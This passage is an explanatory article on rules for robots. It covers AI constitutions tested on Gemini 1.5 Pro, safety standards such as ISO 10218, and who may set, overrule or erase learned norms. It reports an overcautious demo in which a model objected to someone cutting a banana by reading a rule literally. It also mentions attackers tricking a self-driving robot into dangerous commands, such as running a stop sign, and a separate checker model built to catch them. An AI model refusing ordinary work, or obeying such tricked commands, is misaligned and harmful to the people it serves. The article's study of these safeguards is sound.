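The researchers could also use a model to amend a rule automatically. The model generates a case where the rule fails, rewrites the rule to cover it, and repeats the process. For example, Asimov's ban on injuring a human being might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended version refers to minimising harm.

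To test the constitutions, researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google has long since replaced, whether various instructions were acceptable, and compared its answers with people's. In "adversary" mode, they also told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still obey its constitution.

| Constitution | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
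| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Short appeal to what a good person would do, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best result Sermanet and colleagues report, 84.3%, is the average of the two modes. In normal use, the model scored only about four points higher with the longest constitution than with none, and slightly higher still with a couple of sentences about being a good person. Even the four-point gain is uncertain, because the model without a constitution had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable, which is a vaguer question than whether it violated a rule.

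Detailed rules mainly helped when the model's own judgement had gone bad. A model with corrupted values will interpret "do what a good person would do" differently, but it will still understand "do not exit the fenced area" the same way. Detail also makes the rules longer. The best constitution has nearly 300,000 characters, about as many as a short novel, so the safety officer would need far more than an afternoon to read it. Amending rules doesn't always help. Ten rounds of amendment lowered the average for Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%.

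The model also has to interpret a written rule. In a live demonstration, the model objected to somebody cutting a banana because its constitution required care with fragile items. It correctly refused to let a knife near a hand, but it also protected an egg as a living thing, which some people would endorse. The problem here is that the model applied the wording of a rule without regard to its purpose.

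Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate "safety brain" that would check every command before it reaches the robot's body. They didn't build the complete system, but they tested a second model on seven commands that an attacker had tricked a self-driving robot into producing, such as running a stop sign. With suitable prompts, the checker caught all seven even without a constitution, so the result supports having a second check more than having a constitution. All seven commands were dangerous, however, so a checker that rejected everything would have scored just as well. A newer benchmark, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), measures how often models violate written limits that apply to a particular robot's body.

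### What a safety standard fixes

Industry builds in far fewer rules than these constitutions do, but it fixes them more firmly. A new edition of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, replaced the 2011 edition in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers robot applications and the cells they run in. Since 2016, a companion specification, ISO/TS 15066, has covered robots that work near people. The requirements for shared work cover things such as stopping, speed, distance and contact force.

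A robot can calculate a safe distance from things it can measure. Suppose a worker walks towards an arm at 1.6 metres per second and the arm needs half a second to stop. The worker covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the arm must start braking while the worker is farther away than that, with an allowance for its own movement and for sensor errors. The calculation doesn't depend on who the worker is, what the arm is holding or whose turn it is, and the arm should not be able to learn a shorter distance from praise for fast work.

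ISO 10218 is a standard for industrial robots, so it wasn't written for places like an office kitchen, and it has no rules about who owns a tool. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviews 121 studies of humanoid safety from 2021 to 2025 and finds that standards lag behind the technology and that most research concerns physical safety.

The standard suggests a reasonable test for other rules. A rule is a good candidate for building in if one violation could do serious harm, nearly every workplace would want it, and the robot can reliably detect when it applies. A limit on contact force easily meets all three conditions. "Leave other people's belongings alone" is wanted almost everywhere, but a violation usually does little harm and the robot often can't tell who owns what. It works better as a default that people can refine, and the robot has to learn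 who owns particular objects, such as a mug on a desk.

Some rules should be built in even though they pass only part of the test. One example is a ban on filming in bathrooms. People may never find out that a robot has broken this rule, so the robot may get no reaction to learn from.

### Who may teach, overrule or erase a norm

Once a robot can learn norms, someone has to decide whose instructions it should accept. Baxter threw away Xuan's object because Jake claimed to own it. A robot that took instructions only from an administrator would have avoided that mistake, but it would learn about Casey's mug only if Casey filed a request.

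For property and privacy, one workable policy is to let anyone add a restriction but let only the person it protects lift it. Jake could tell the robot to leave an object alone, but he couldn't lift a restriction that protects Xuan. The policy does little harm when the speaker is honest, since the robot merely leaves something where it is. A prankster could still forbid one object after another until the robot had nothing left to do, so restrictions from strangers might lapse at the end of the day unless someone affected by them confirms them.

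Overruling a norm is different from changing it. In an emergency, a nurse may send the robot into a room it has learned not to enter, but the norm should still hold the next day. A robot that counts every exception as evidence against the norm would gradually forget it on a ward with many emergencies, so it has to record the nurse's order as an exception, with her name and the reason. Stopping the robot should require less authority than overruling a norm. Anyone should be able to halt a moving arm, including a visitor who has no right to send the robot away.

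How easily people can erase a norm depends on how the robot stores it. If a norm learned from Casey is a separate entry, Casey can have it deleted on leaving the company. If the robot has absorbed it into a reward function or a network's weights along with thousands of other lessons, nobody can isolate it, and engineers may have to retrain the robot without the relevant examples. Deleting a separate entry can also remove the explanation for a past decision. If the robot refused a colleague's request on Monday because of the norm and someone erases it on Tuesday, the colleague can no longer find out why it refused. The company could keep a dated record outside the robot's active rules, though Casey might reasonably want that record deleted eventually too.

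Somebody also needs the authority to change built-in rules. Sermanet and colleagues insist that humans have the final say over a constitution, and they expect new users to add and remove parts to suit their needs. But the person who edits the rules isn't always the person they protect. A householder could delete the rule that stops the robot from filming guests, and a manager could delete the one that stops it from reporting how long each worker spends in the break room. Owners shouldn't be able to change rules like these, so manufacturers and regulators have to control them.

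A robot can leave some disputes for people to settle. In *Extended Norms* (2022), Arnold and Scheutz argue that neither learned preferences nor explicit norms may be enough in real settings, and they ask where accountable decisions should be made. On a hospital ward, the nurse in charge will often be the right person to decide. If a patient's daughter tells the robot to leave the curtains open and the patient's husband tells it to close them, the robot can leave them as they are and call the nurse.
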